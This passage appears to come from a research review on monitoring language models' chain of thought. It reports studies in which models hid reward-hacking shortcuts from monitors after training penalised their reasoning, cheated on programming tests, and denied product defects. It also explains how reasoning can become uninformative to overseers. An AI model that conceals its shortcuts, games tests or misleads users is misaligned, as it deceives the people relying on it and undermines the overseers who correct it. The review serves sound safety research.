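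Most of the data came from small Qwen3 models working on 180 mathematics problems. Only 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Judges without special training did better than chance. But the best judge scored only about a ninth of the maximum that noise in the data allowed, on a measure that combines precision with the share of consequential steps found.

Training the judges on examples helped mainly when the model had answered wrongly. In those cases, 55–60% of the steps that the better judges ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, close to the maximum possible given the noise. When the model had answered correctly, the figure was 8–16%, compared with a possible maximum of 72%. Wrong answers may have been easier partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer.

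The judges were language models, so people might do better, but these results give human reviewers good reason to doubt their impression of which step was the breakthrough. The problem is worst for correct answers, which reviewers are least likely to scrutinize. Reviewers can still check whether each step is true and follows from the others. To learn which steps changed the outcome, they should restart the model from different points instead of relying on how the text reads.

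A step with no advantage can still be useful, though. If a model is certain to write 23 − 20 = 3 when it solves the apple problem, that step has no advantage, but the answer may still depend on the 3. So the finding that few steps are consequential doesn't mean that the rest are unnecessary.

This also weakens another of the paper's conclusions, that with reasoning mode on, the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began. Du and colleagues infer this from the share of responses likely to end correctly from the first step, which rose from 24% to 61%. But the model finished its reasoning every time they restarted it, so a high probability at the first step shows only that the model reliably reaches the right answer. It could still need to write out its reasoning to get there.

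Du and colleagues also used the measure to study the effect of hints. The smallest Qwen3 model judged whether people in 100 stories had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested a verdict. In most responses with the hint, no step changed the likely verdict, even if it mentioned the hint. A disclosure test would count a response that mentioned the hint as faithful, even though its reasoning had done little to change the outcome.

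This result may not hold for other models. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied the same measure to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using the same collection of stories. Consequential steps appeared in 15% of its responses without a hint and 24% with one, though that difference could be due to chance.

### How training changes the signal

Developers usually reward only a model's answer, so training puts little pressure on its reasoning to look good. The reasoning can therefore contain things that developers would penalise in an answer. Korbak and colleagues list several ways monitors could lose this advantage. A developer might directly reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive. Training a model's answers to look good can also affect its reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. With enough training on answers alone, the reasoning might drift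 away from ordinary language.

Developers can use a monitor during training to penalise a model whenever the monitor finds a bad intention. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a small amount of this training can make models both more capable and better behaved. But according to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's research shows that models penalised for "bad thoughts" learn to write harmless reasoning and continue to misbehave. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, however, describes earlier results on whether training harms monitorability as inconsistent.

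Developers can also apply this pressure by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but among the shortcuts the model took, the share it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

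*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The 61% is the fall in how often words related to cheating appeared. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common, although someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

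In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The penalised run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the same mistake might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere. By the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor would have become less reliable but not useless. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

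Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that these mistakes make it harder to know how well-behaved current models are. A model's reasoning might mislead researchers into believing that a harmful action was unintentional. If developers use that model's reasoning to start training the next one, the new model could also learn to produce misleading reasoning. Redwood Research adds that preserving monitorability wasn't one of Anthropic's main priorities, because the company's risk report doesn't rely much on it.

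### Training models to be easier to monitor

Anwar and colleagues tried to use training to make reasoning more informative. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain *z* and its output *o* is

(1 / length of *o*) × [log *P*(*o* | *z*) − log(average of *P*(*o*) over all the chains)].

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning but averages 0.2 across all the chains. The difference in the brackets is then log 4, so the reward is positive. If the output is equally likely after every chain, as it would be if the model had chosen it before reasoning, the reward is zero. The method focuses on the least informative reasoning. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow from a given chain, so that words keep their usual meaning.

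The reward depends on how closely the reasoning and the output are connected, and the training doesn't use a monitor's judgments or examples of bad behaviour. Google's accidental penalty, by contrast, encouraged the model to stop writing about shortcuts, even if it continued to take them.

The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to have uninformative reasoning. One cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the visible tests. Another, a customer support model, often denied that products had defects.

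| Model | What the researchers measured | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programs that cheated | 86.3 | 26.6 |
| Programming | Cheating programs that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 |
| Programming | Other programs that the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Customer support | Responses that denied a defect | 55.6 | 24.5 |
| Customer support | Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5 | 93.1 |

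Both models misbehaved less, and the monitor caught more of the misbehaviour that remained. In the programming test, the share of programs with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement, because when the researchers rewarded length alone, the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

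Reasoning can also lose information in a more ordinary way, when developers train a model to write less so that it is cheaper to run. Doing this to GPT-OSS-120B lowered a judge's rating of its reasoning on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The rating combined completeness and clarity. Anwar and colleagues' method recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length.

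The evidence is more mixed for models that the researchers hadn't first made worse. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, a monitor that read part of a model's reasoning became better at predicting whether the response would be safe. Its average accuracy across safe and unsafe responses rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. The share of GPT-OSS-20B's responses with a consequential step rose from 15% to 18% without a hint and from 24% to 32% with one, but either increase could be due to chance. *Learning to Be Monitored*, also from October 2026, develops three other training methods to make the influence of a change, such as a hint, easier to detect.

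Anwar and colleagues distinguish three reasons monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the necessary information, it may contain the information in a form that readers can't understand, or the monitor may misjudge clear reasoning. Their method mainly addresses the first, so it wouldn't have helped the jury of language models that misjudged the analysis of a security flaw. Anwar and colleagues also say researchers still need to find out how well the improvements hold up under further training or against a model that tries to avoid detection.
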